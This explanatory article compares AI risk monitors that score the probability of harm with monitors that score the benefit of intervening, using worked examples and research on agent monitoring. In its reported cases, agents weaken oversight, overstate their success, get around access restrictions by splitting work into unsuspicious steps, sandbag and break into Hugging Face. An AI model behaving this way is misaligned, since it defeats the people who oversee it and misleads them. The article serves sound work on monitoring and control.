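# Whether AI risk monitors should predict harm or the effect of intervening

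## What a monitor's score decides, and the two things it can estimate

An AI monitor is a model or rule that scores what another AI system writes or does and triggers a response when the score is high. Developers use monitors on chatbots and agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or web browser. The response, or intervention, may be a human review, a block on the next action, a rollback of what the agent has done, or a handoff to another model or a person.

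Reviewers have time to read only a small part of what monitors flag, so a score is mainly used to choose which cases they see. A developer can design the score to estimate the probability that a case ends in harm if nobody intervenes, or how much intervening would change that probability. Sometimes both estimates rank cases in the same order. When they don't, the choice between them determines which harms reviewers have a chance to stop. Courts, hospitals and social programmes have dealt with the same problem for longer, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

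### From output to outcome

A monitor for agents usually works on a trajectory, the record of the agent's actions, its tool calls and their results. Some monitors are classifiers trained on labelled trajectories, some apply explicit safety rules, and many are general language models with written instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model monitor that Transluce, an AI research organisation, ran over about 8,600 real coding sessions. The judge model follows a rubric to flag whether a given misbehaviour is present in each transcript, and it also marks tough calls and severity. In the public part of the data, the judge found severe attempts to weaken oversight in 1.9% of sessions and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%.

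A score becomes a decision through a threshold or a queue. With a threshold, every case above a fixed value raises an alarm, and the number of alarms rises and falls with traffic. With a queue, the number of reviews is fixed: reviewers start at the top and stop when their time runs out. Many systems use both. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, study a set-up in which a monitor raises a batch of alarms, a separate model puts them in order, and people inspect only as many as a fixed budget allows. (Their queue puts the likely false alarms first, so that reviewers can find and clear them.)

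The main constraint is the budget for review. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during tests and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At five minutes each, the flagged transcripts would take one person more than 380 working years to read, and Anthropic gave the job to its own models. Even a small collection can be too long for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The agents had left only about 1,300 transcripts, but many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis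 to review them.

False alarms use up much of the time that remains. Yan and colleagues examined 510 alarms across four pairings of a monitor with a dataset. Depending on the pairing, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe trajectories. False and genuine alarms were also mixed together when ranked by the monitors' scores, so no cutoff separated them cleanly.

When misbehaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Hall and Thompson tested language models as auditors, set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts. The strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Suppose an auditor with the same false alarm rate caught 80% of misbehaviour and screened 10,000 sessions, 2% of which contained misbehaviour. It would catch 160 of the 200 bad sessions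 and raise 490 false alarms, so about three in four alarms would be false. These inputs come from different behaviours and datasets, so the result is only a rough guide to scale.

The score does not control what happens after the alarm. A reviewer who has read the transcript still has to release the case, stop the agent, undo something or pass the work on, and that action can succeed or fail. Timing also matters, because agents can make irreversible mistakes early in a run. For this reason, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to estimate agents' reliability, that a confidence score on the final step comes too late to be useful and that an agent needs an estimate during the run.

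### Potential outcomes

Let Y = 1 mean that a case ends in harm and Y = 0 that it does not. Statisticians describe the effect of an intervention by giving every case two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome the case would have if nobody intervened, and Y(1) is the outcome it would have with the intervention. The treatment effect is the difference between them, averaged over all cases or over cases of one kind. An ordinary log never holds both values for the same case: if a reviewer stopped the agent, the log shows Y(1), and Y(0) stays unknown. (Data in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone records have what statisticians call selective labels.)

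Write x for everything the monitor has available at the moment of scoring, such as the trajectory so far. The two scores are then:

- harm score = P(Y(0) = 1 | x)
- effect score = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x)

P(Y(0) = 1 | x) is the probability of harm without intervention among cases that look like x. The effect score is this probability minus the probability of harm with intervention, so it is positive when intervening lowers the chance of harm. A score of 0.16 means that intervening in 100 such cases would prevent 16 harms on average.

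An effect score is specific to one intervention. A block, a rollback and a handoff to a stronger model each have their own outcome, Y(1), and one may change what happens in a case where another would not. The outcome without the intervention, Y(0), must be specified too, because other safeguards, such as access limits or a later code review, usually stay in place. If those safeguards change, so does Y(0).

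Many working monitors estimate neither quantity directly. A judge like Transluce's labels whether a transcript contains a certain behaviour. To use that label as a harm score, a developer has to assume that the behaviour leads to harm, and does so about equally often across the cases being compared. An agent that deletes a failing test from a throwaway script and one that deletes a failing test from payment software may get the same flag, even though the second deletion is more likely to cause harm.

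### Four kinds of case

With two potential outcomes that each take two values, every case is one of four kinds. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a score based on both potential outcomes, describes these for judges deciding whether to release an arrested person or require cash bail, where harm is a new arrest. Some defendants would not be rearrested under either decision, and some would be rearrested under both. Bail would prevent a new arrest for a third group and cause one for the rest.

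The same division applies to a software agent and its reviewer. An agent that clears out temporary files is safe whether or not anyone reviews it. An agent that is about to delete a live customer database is a preventable case if the reviewer sees the command in time and blocks it. Imai and colleagues use "backlash" for harm that happens only because of the intervention, such as when a reviewer pauses an agent halfway through moving a database and leaves the system broken, when the agent would have finished safely. If the agent has already sent a password to an outside server and the attacker has used it, the harm occurs with or without review.

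| Kind of case | Y(0) | Y(1) | Adds to harm score | Adds to effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe either way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Backlash | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmed either way | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

A monitor cannot identify which kind a single case is, so its scores are averages over cases that look alike. The harm score is the share of those cases that is preventable plus the share harmed either way. The effect score is the preventable share minus the backlash share.

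A harm score cannot separate preventable cases from those harmed either way. If 60 of every 100 cases in a group would end in harm without review, the score is 0.60 whether review would prevent all 60 harms or none. More data and a better model of Y(0) would not help, because Y(0) is the same for both kinds of case. The score also cannot separate safe cases from backlash cases, because Y(0) is 0 for both.

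Different groups can also have the same effect score. The score is 0.16 whether 16% of cases are preventable and none are backlash, or 30% are preventable and 14% are backlash. Reviewers might feel quite differently about these two groups, because in the second their own interventions harm about one case in seven.

In every group, the effect score cannot exceed the harm score, because review cannot prevent more harm than would have occurred without it. Review therefore can't have a large benefit when the harm score is very low, but it may have a large benefit or none when the harm score is high.

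*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent runs with the same estimated risk of failure, 0.82. Handing off to a more capable expert would rescue one run. The other would fail whoever took over, so the best course is to quit and save the expense. A rule based only on risk must treat both runs alike. With quitting as a third option, a single effect score is not enough either, because a controller choosing among several actions has to compare the expected result of each.

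### A hundred reviews and two groups

A made-up example shows how much the two orderings can differ. Reviewers have time for 100 of 200 runs, and the runs fall into two groups that the monitor can distinguish.

| | Runs | Harm probability, unreviewed | Harm probability, reviewed | Harm score | Effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Group B | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

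Without review, we expect 60 harms in Group A and 20 in Group B, or 80 in total. Ranking by harm score sends all 100 reviews to Group A, which reduces expected harms there from 60 to 57 and leaves 77 in total. Ranking by effect score sends the reviews to Group B, which reduces expected harms there from 20 to 4 and leaves 64 in total.

If review never causes harm, the figures also determine how many runs of each kind are in each group. Group A has 57 runs that end in harm with or without review, 3 in which review would prevent harm, and 40 that are safe either way. Group B has 4, 16 and 80, respectively. This particular review can't prevent most of the harm in Group A, perhaps because the damage is done before the alarm arrives.

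If review instead halved the chance of harm in both groups, Group A would go from 0.60 to 0.30 and Group B from 0.20 to 0.10. The effect scores would be 0.30 and 0.10, so Group A would rank first on both scores. The two rankings agree whenever review removes a constant fraction of the harm, because the effect score is then the harm score multiplied by that fraction.

Real data may fall anywhere between these patterns, and a simple plot can show where. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) plots the estimated treatment effect against baseline risk, its term for the expected outcome without intervention. The two rankings agree as long as benefit keeps rising with risk, even if the curve bends, and disagree only where it turns down. The example also treats every harm as equally serious. If a harm in Group A were ten times as serious as one in Group B, preventing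 3 harms in Group A would be worth more than preventing 16 in Group B.

### Two meanings of "uplift"

Uplift modelling, which is used in statistics and marketing, predicts the effect of an intervention on each case. A shop might use it to find customers who would buy only if offered a discount. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) describes one way to test a ranking of cases by predicted effect. This measure, Up@20, compares the outcomes of treated and untreated cases within the top 20% of the ranking. Another measure, the Qini score, estimates how much more is gained by treating the top-ranked cases than by treating the same number at random.

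In AI safety, "uplift" more often means the help an AI system gives a person, especially someone trying to do harm, but usage varies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the UK AI Safety Institute, which ties uplift studies to what bad actors could do with AI, with the research organisation RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next.

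Both meanings of "uplift" can apply in one case. A user who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is seeking uplift from the model, and the developer may want an uplift estimate of what human review of that conversation would change. "Effect score" avoids the ambiguity. It also covers interventions that do damage, whereas "uplift" implies improvement, according to the guidelines.

### Calibration, AUROC and regret

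A score is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, one in five cases with a harm score of 0.20 should end in harm if nobody intervenes. Calibration matters most when somebody uses the number itself, such as to weigh the expected harm against the burden of a review.

A monitor can be calibrated for an agent's single steps and badly wrong about its whole runs. If each step of a ten-step run has a 90% chance of success, the whole run succeeds 35% of the time when errors are independent, but 90% of the time when they all fall in the same few runs. Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints along a run. In their tests, averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

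AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Rescaling a score can correct its calibration without changing its AUROC, as long as the cases stay in the same order. In the agent experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the failure score had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed frequencies, of 0.06.

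Regret measures decisions. It is the utility that a decision rule loses compared with the best available action in each case, where utility is the value of the outcome minus the cost of whatever the controller did. A rule that always picks the best action has a regret of zero, however poor its probabilities. (Imai and colleagues use the word differently, for a penalty that a decision-maker attaches to the outcome another decision would have brought, such as having demanded bail from somebody who would not have reoffended anyway.)

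A harm score's regret can change while its calibration and AUROC stay the same, because regret depends on how much review reduces harm in each group. In the two-group example above, the harm score is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.71. Ranking by it prevents 3 harms, while the best use of 100 reviews would prevent 16, so its regret is 13 harms. If review halved the chance of harm in both groups, the same score would have the same calibration and AUROC but zero regret.

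## The case for scoring the probability of harm

Ranking cases by harm score works as well as ranking them by effect score when review removes the same fraction of the risk in every group. Defenders of harm scores can argue that many responses come close to doing this, and that a harm score is easier to build, check and reuse than an effect score. They can also argue that reviewers have reasons to read dangerous cases even when they can't prevent the harm.

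### Chow's rule

The decision theory behind harm scores comes from pattern recognition, such as the automatic reading of printed characters. A system that is unsure of a character can reject it and leave it to a person. Chow (1970) described the best rule for deciding when to reject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the system should reject a case when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from a rejection. If an error is five times as bad as a rejection, the system should reject every character it has more than a 20% chance of misreading.

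Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives a rejected case always gets it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. People who review AI agents sometimes fail, so a monitor's version of the rule needs a success rate. Let p be the probability of harm if nobody intervenes, L the loss if harm occurs, c the cost of intervening, and e the fraction of the risk that intervening removes. The expected losses are:

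- without intervention: pL
- with intervention: c + (1 − e)pL

Intervening is the cheaper choice when c is less than epL, which means:

p > c/(eL)

If c, e and L are the same for every case, the right-hand side is a fixed number. The developer then only has to estimate p for each case, so a calibrated harm score is enough to make the best choice. Suppose a review costs $50, the harm would cost $5,000, and review removes half the risk. The threshold is 50/(0.5 × 5,000), or 2%. If review removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 10%. If it removed a hundredth, the threshold would be 100%, and no case would be worth reviewing.

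*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case falls on. An error therefore does no damage if the estimate stays on the correct side. In the $50 example, a monitor that scores a case at 0.30 when the true probability is 0.60 still triggers the right decision.

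*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to agents that answer questions about hospital records by writing database queries. Its monitor, Sentinel, uses the agent's reasoning, queries and results to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, and withholds the answer if that probability is too low. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and withholding an answer earns 0 if the database could have answered the question. Relative to the score for a correct answer, withholding always gives up 1 point, but it prevents a loss of 1 + λ points when the answer is wrong. Here e is 1, because nobody can act on an answer they never receive. The formula therefore gives a threshold of 1/(1 + λ), so Sentinel should withhold an answer when the chance of error exceeds 50% at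 λ = 1, 20% at λ = 4 and 10% at λ = 9.

The best agent tested used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and only 54% of the answers it delivered were correct. At λ = 1, Sentinel raised this to 69% by cutting the share of questions answered from 84% to 55%, and the average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. At λ = 9, the agent scored −3.02 without Sentinel. With Sentinel, it delivered almost no answers and scored 0.03, the same score as refusing every question. Withholding suits Chow's rule unusually well because withholding works equally well on every wrong answer.

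### When harm and effect give the same ranking

A team with a fixed number of reviews needs an order more than a threshold. Suppose review removes the same fraction e of the risk in every case, where e is greater than 0 and at most 1. Write p(x) for the harm score, P(Y(0) = 1 | x). Then:

- P(Y(1) = 1 | x) = (1 − e)p(x)
- effect score = p(x) − (1 − e)p(x) = e·p(x)

Because e is positive, e·p(x) is greater than e·p(x′) exactly when p(x) is greater than p(x′), for any two cases x and x′. The two scores therefore put all cases in the same order. The expected number of harms prevented is e times the sum of the harm scores of the reviewed cases. If the developer has time for k reviews, choosing the k cases with the highest harm scores prevents the most harms in expectation, and the developer can do this without knowing e.

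The proof also works if review causes harm in a fixed share b of the cases that would otherwise have been safe. The effect score is then e·p(x) − b(1 − p(x)), or (e + b)p(x) − b. This still rises with p(x), so the order of cases stays the same, but reviewers should now leave alone any case with p(x) below b/(e + b). Lin and colleagues also conclude that a threshold on risk is optimal when benefit rises with risk, but they warn that agents may not meet this condition.

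In the two-group example, review removed 80% of the risk in Group B but only 5% in Group A. Suppose it removed 80% in both:

| | Harm probability, unreviewed | Harm probability, reviewed | Effect score | Harms prevented by 100 reviews | Harms left in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 48 | 32 |
| Group B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 16 | 64 |

Both scores now rank Group A first, so all the reviews go there and prevent 48 harms. Sending them to Group B would prevent 16. A developer who estimated effects badly and ranked Group B first would therefore prevent 32 fewer harms, which is more than the shortfall of 13 from ranking by probability of harm in the original example.

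The harm ranking can be right even if success rates differ. Group A has three times the risk of Group B, so it should come first as long as review is more than a third as effective there as in Group B. If review removes 80% of the risk in Group B, it has to remove more than about 27% in Group A. In general, a harm ranking puts two cases in the wrong order only when the ratio of their success rates favors the lower-risk case by more than the ratio of their risks favors the other. An alarming session may be a hundred times as risky as a routine one, and review would have to be more than a hundred times as effective on the routine session to reverse their order. The argument is weaker near the cutoff of a queue, where cases have similar harm scores and a modest difference in success rates can change which one deserves the last review.

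Some responses work more consistently than others. A block that stops a command before it runs may work about equally well on most commands. Review after the fact works only if the damage is slow or reversible. Responses that rely on persuading people can fail where risk is highest. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) estimated from a field experiment on student aid reminders that sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply would do worse than choosing students at random.

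### Reuse, checking and labels

A harm score doesn't depend on who the reviewers are or what they do after an alarm. Suppose the developer in the $50 example replaces human review with an automatic block that removes 95% of the risk but costs $200 in interrupted work. The threshold rises from 2% to about 4%, but the model that estimates p doesn't change. An effect score built for human review might rank cases wrongly when used with the block, and the developer would need new data on what happens to blocked sessions.

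Song and colleagues used one model of correctness both to stop runs partway through and to withhold finished answers. At λ = 1, Sentinel's stopping decisions saved 13% to 28% of the agents' steps with little or no loss in score. The researchers still had to calibrate the model's estimate separately for each use. They also had to find the threshold for stopping by experiment, because acting on an early estimate can end a run that would have produced a correct answer.

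Reusing a harm score means assuming again that e is about the same in every case. A developer who keeps the old ranking after changing the response may not notice that different cases now benefit most. The harm score can also become outdated if the developer updates the agent.

Harm scores are easier to check than effect scores, because no single case provides an outcome for checking an effect score. With harm scores, a developer can eventually observe whether harm occurred in every unreviewed case and use those outcomes to measure calibration. But reviewers tend to intervene in the cases with the highest harm scores, where the score matters most, so those cases provide the fewest outcomes without intervention.

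The same outcomes also serve as training labels, so a developer can learn a harm score from ordinary logs of runs that nobody interrupted. Song and colleagues collected runs on 6,179 training questions and labelled every intermediate point with the run's final outcome, so each run supplied several training examples. Learning an effect score requires comparable cases with and without the intervention. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) reports that effect estimates are often noisy enough that predicting outcomes can lead to better targeting. That advantage depends on outcomes being a good guide to effects. Otherwise, extra labels make the harm score more precise without improving the choice of cases.

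### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the complete record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning and tool calls. It judges whether the agent acted against the user's intentions or broke company rules, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. Possible problems go to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams.

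Over about five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers, and many of those came from OpenAI's own tests. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, as SecurityBrief New Zealand also reported.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. A team can read all of them, so their order matters much less than the threshold for raising an alert. OpenAI estimated that three kinds of misbehaviour, getting around restrictions, deceiving users and hiding uncertainty, each made up less than 1% of traffic. Even 0.1% would be 10,000 sessions in every ten million, far more than the number of alerts. Much of the selection therefore depends on the severity level, which grades how serious the behaviour looks rather than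 how likely it is to lead to harm.

The argument that harm labels are plentiful is also weaker for severe harms. OpenAI's logs may contain many small failures, but they had no top-level alerts and no confirmed examples of the failures it considered most severe. It had seen sabotage, scheming and sandbagging only in artificial tests. A developer in that position can't learn the probability of those harms from ordinary outcomes and has to rely on simulated cases.

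OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from custom or local set-ups. METR later estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94% for the system on and before July 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The two estimates may not refer to the same traffic.

The March figures measure how much the monitor reads, how fast it works and how many alerts it raises. The monitor flagged every case that OpenAI employees had reported, plus others that they had not. OpenAI could not estimate how many problems the monitor missed in ordinary use. The monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent covertly tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considered the test unrealistically easy. None of these figures measures harm prevented or compares reviewed sessions with similar sessions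 that nobody reviewed.

Such a comparison would matter because the monitor reads a session only after it ends. By then, an agent may already have deleted cloud data. OpenAI expected the monitor to help more against slow-moving threats, such as poisoned training data or sabotaged research, where catching an early action can prevent later damage. The success rate e probably differs a great deal between these harms, though Chow's rule assumes it doesn't. OpenAI planned to add a way to block risky actions before they run, which could make the success rate more similar across harms.

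By October, OpenAI had several layers of monitoring, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigation and human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the monitoring is meant to let responders intervene before incidents escalate. A count of alerts can't show whether the company is meeting that goal, because the goal concerns the effect of intervening.

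### Reasons to review besides prevention

Reviewing a session can be useful even if it changes nothing in that session. In one session that OpenAI examined, an agent was denied access and tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting its work into small steps so that none would look suspicious. It eventually found a permitted solution, so there was little left to prevent. But the investigation showed that the developer's instructions had inadvertently encouraged the workarounds. OpenAI revised the instructions after this and similar cases, and the behaviour became less common, although it did not disappear.

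A defender of effect scores can count the repair as an effect of the review by including later cases in the outcome. Counting the repair changes how many risky cases are worth reviewing. In the original example, 100 reviews prevent only 3 harms in Group A. Suppose that the Group A runs share a fault, that any ten reviews would reveal it, and that repairing it would prevent 30 harms next month. Using ten reviews on Group A and 90 on Group B would prevent about 15 harms now and 30 later, while using all 100 on Group A would prevent 3 now and the same 30 later.

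In practice, nobody knows beforehand which ten cases will reveal a fault, or how valuable finding it will be. A high harm score at least points to places where something is going wrong, and that may be the best guide available when a system is new. The score becomes a worse guide as faults become familiar, because investigators may learn almost nothing from the hundredth example of a known fault, even if it scores as high as the first.

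Flags also create a record of what a developer knew. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI's finding that as early as late May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board and gaining disallowed internet access. The observation did not prevent the break-in, but it allows outsiders to ask why the company did not do more. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and began introducing a process for reporting such issues internally. A developer that recorded only cases where intervention was likely to help could leave out serious harms that nobody could stop.

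However, a developer can easily keep a record of every high harm score and still assign reviewers to the cases where intervening is predicted to have the most effect. This is less satisfactory where accountability means that a named person has examined the case and answered for the decision.

There may be a duty to review some cases even when little can be done about them. Suppose an agent has probably sent a patient's records to a stranger. The hospital can't take them back, but it arguably owes the patient an investigation and an explanation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* accepts that in some areas there are strong moral reasons to prioritize by baseline risk instead of considering average welfare alone.

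A developer could treat such a duty as a minimum, reviewing every case it covers and assigning the remaining reviews by effect. If the duty covers enough cases to fill the review budget, the result is the same as ranking by harm. A developer could also give more weight to benefits for people at higher risk. This narrows the gap between the two approaches, but *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that targeting by effect still did better on every dataset it compared, even when the effect estimates were biased.

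## The case for scoring the effect of intervening

A reviewer can either leave an agent's run alone or intervene. The value of intervening is the difference between the results of those two choices, and even a perfect harm score predicts only the result of leaving the run alone.

If a team knew the true effect of each review, no ranking would prevent more harm than ranking by effect. Suppose the team reviews a case with an effect score of 0.05 and skips one with a score of 0.20. Swapping them would prevent 0.15 more harms on average. Once the team has made every such swap, it is reviewing the cases with the highest effect scores, and no further swap helps. Unlike the argument for harm scores, this one requires no assumption about how benefit varies with risk. Poor estimates can cancel the advantage of ranking by effect, so the argument is strongest as a claim about what a monitor should try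 to estimate.

### Intervention advantage

Zhang and colleagues include costs in the comparison. Let h be the agent's run so far, and let Q(h) be the expected utility of an action taken at that point, after subtracting its costs. Then:

- intervention advantage = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

With only these two actions available, a controller should intervene when the advantage is positive. The failure score is the probability that continuing produces a utility of zero or less, so it depends only on what happens if the agent continues.

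The advantage is closely related to the effect score. If harm costs L, intervening costs c and nothing else matters, then:

- Q_continue(h) = −L × P(Y(0) = 1 | h)
- Q_intervene(h) = −c − L × P(Y(1) = 1 | h)
- intervention advantage = L × effect score − c

Intervening is worthwhile when the effect score exceeds c/L, the cost of intervening divided by the loss from the harm. For a $50 review and a $5,000 harm, that threshold is 1%. This is equivalent to the 2% threshold on the harm score that Chow's rule gave when review removed half the risk. But if the success rate of review differs between cases, the threshold on the harm score has to differ too, while the threshold on the effect score stays at 1%.

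Lin and colleagues adopt intervention advantage in their survey as the quantity that matters for decisions about agents.

The two runs with a failure risk of 0.82, one of which an expert could rescue, show what a controller loses without it. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and a handoff to the expert costs 0.05. Continuing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 in both runs. If the expert succeeds 95% of the time in run A, and no more often than the agent in run B, the expected utilities are:

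| Action | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand off | 0.85 | −0.69 | 0.08 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action in each run | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 |

A controller that has only the failure score does best to hand off both A and B, for an average of 0.08. If it could tell them apart, it would hand off A and quit B, raising the average to 0.425.

### When a score is enough for the decision

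Zhang and colleagues use "summary" to mean anything a controller computes from a run, such as a failure score or a list of scores. A summary is sufficient for control if some rule that uses only the summary picks a best action in every run, except for a set of runs with zero probability. Such a summary can leave out almost everything about a run, as long as it never gives the same value to two runs that have no best action in common.

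The paper's first proposition is that, when the only actions are continuing and intervening, a summary is sufficient exactly when it determines whether the intervention advantage is positive or negative. The size of the advantage doesn't matter, and neither do ties, where both actions are equally good. Suppose two runs share the same summary, but intervening helps in one and hurts in the other. Any rule based only on the summary must intervene in both or neither, so it gets one of them wrong.

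A harm score passes this test if all runs with the same score have the same best action. It can pass even when intervening wouldn't help the riskiest runs. For example, if intervening is worthwhile only when the risk is between 0.30 and 0.70, the score is sufficient for choosing the best action, but the controller needs two thresholds instead of one.

If a summary isn't sufficient, the utility lost by relying on it is:

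- Gap(g) = E[max Q_a(h)] − E[max E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]]

Here g is the summary, Q_a is the expected utility of action a, and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the expected utility of a controller that picks the best action in every run. The second is the expected utility of a controller that picks the action with the best average over all runs with the same summary. For runs A and B the loss is 0.425 − 0.08 = 0.345 per run. The loss remains even when the controller's averages are exact.

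Zhang and colleagues also prove a minimum for this loss. Suppose several runs have the same score, but one action is best by at least some margin in one share of them, and a different action is best by at least that margin in another share. Any rule based on the score then loses at least the margin times the smaller share. In the example, handing off is best by 0.85 in half the runs and quitting is best by 0.64 in the other half, so the loss is at least 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32.

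A rule that often chooses the wrong action does not necessarily lose much utility. In a simulation of 50,000 states, some recoverable and others not, the best rule based on failure probability chose the wrong action in 18.1% of states and lost 0.038 in utility per state.

The loss can be much larger when expert time is scarce. If quitting were impossible in the example, a fully informed controller would hand off A and let B continue, for an average of 0.105. Handing off both would average 0.08, a loss of only 0.025, because an unnecessary handoff lowers the result by just 0.05. But if the expert had time for only one run, a controller given equal scores for A and B would have to choose at random, and the expected loss would be 0.385 per run. Review teams usually face this kind of limit. They also need to know the size of the advantage as well as its sign, because they have to choose between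 cases that would all benefit.

### What recalibration cannot change

A developer whose harm score leads to poor decisions may try to recalibrate it. Recalibration usually applies a strictly increasing function T, which changes the numbers but keeps the cases in order. For any score g(h) and threshold t:

- T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t

Recalibration therefore doesn't change which sets of cases a threshold can select. Suppose three runs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and a team reviews everything above 0.85. After the developer corrects the scores to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, a threshold of 0.40 selects the same two runs. Runs A and B from the previous example still have equal scores, so no threshold can separate them. The same holds for several thresholds if the order of the actions stays fixed.

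Calibration can still be useful despite this result. If the team kept its old threshold of 0.85 after the correction, it would review neither run. Rules that set the threshold from the loss assigned to each outcome, such as Chow's, also depend on accurate probabilities. Calibration can help a team find the best threshold on a harm score, but doing better than that threshold requires other information. Some recalibration methods even discard information. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps, so it can give the same value to cases that previously had different scores.

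### When failure probability is sufficient

The failure probability is enough to decide whether to intervene if the intervention always succeeds. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −0.5, and checking subtracts 0.1. If checking always gives the correct answer, it scores 0.9. With a failure probability of p, continuing without checking has an expected score of (1 − p) − 0.5p, or 1 − 1.5p. Checking is therefore better when p exceeds 1/15, or about 7%, and quitting is never best.

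At the opposite extreme, the intervention never helps, so a controller should never use it and gains nothing from a better way of choosing cases. Using a failure score can lose much only if some alternative to continuing helps in some cases and the score groups those cases with others that need a different action. If effect scores bring only a small gain, the developer may therefore need a better intervention rather than a better monitor.

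Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest experimental gains came from one simulated environment of household tasks. In their live test, they also couldn't separate the benefit of better handoffs from the benefit of knowing when to quit. These limits concern how often the loss is large in practice, and they don't affect the proofs.

### The triage score

Courts and hospitals face the same choice between ranking by danger and ranking by benefit. In a January 2026 talk, Imai and colleagues traced triage to Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's military surgeon, who treated the worst wounds first. Modern triage instead gives priority to the patients who would benefit most from treatment.

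A risk score for bail predicts whether a defendant would be rearrested after release. Imai and colleagues propose a triage score made up of four probabilities, one for each kind of case: safe either way, preventable, backlash and harmed either way. The decision-maker assigns a utility to each decision in each kind of case, then chooses the decision with the highest expected utility.

A risk score is the special case in which those utilities depend only on what a defendant would do if released. Cash bail must then have the same utility whether it prevents a defendant's crime or the defendant commits one anyway. It must also have the same utility whether the defendant would commit no crime with or without bail, or would commit one only because of bail.

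Imai and colleagues distinguish two parts of a utility. The standard part depends on the decision and what happens afterwards, such as a new arrest after release. The counterfactual part depends on what would have happened under the other decision. Suppose a judge imposes bail and the defendant isn't rearrested. Standard utilities give this result the same value whether or not the bail was necessary, while counterfactual utilities can give it a lower value if the defendant wouldn't have been rearrested after release either.

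For the bail data, the researchers set the cost of a new arrest after release at 1 and varied three other numbers. The cost of imposing bail is c, and the cost of a new arrest after bail is k, which lies between 0 and 1. The third, r, is the regret at having imposed bail on someone who would have been fine without it. (The matching regret at having released someone who would have been fine on bail is rk.) Combining their utilities gives the expected gain from bail over release:

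- gain = (1 + r) × [P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − k × P(Y(1) = 1 | x)] − c − r(1 − k)

When k is 0, the second probability disappears and the gain depends only on the harm score. When k is 1, the expression in square brackets is the effect score. In this model, then, ranking by harm gives no weight to a crime after bail. A value between 0 and 1 would suit a judge who considers a crime after release worse than the same crime after bail, perhaps because the public would blame the judge more for it.

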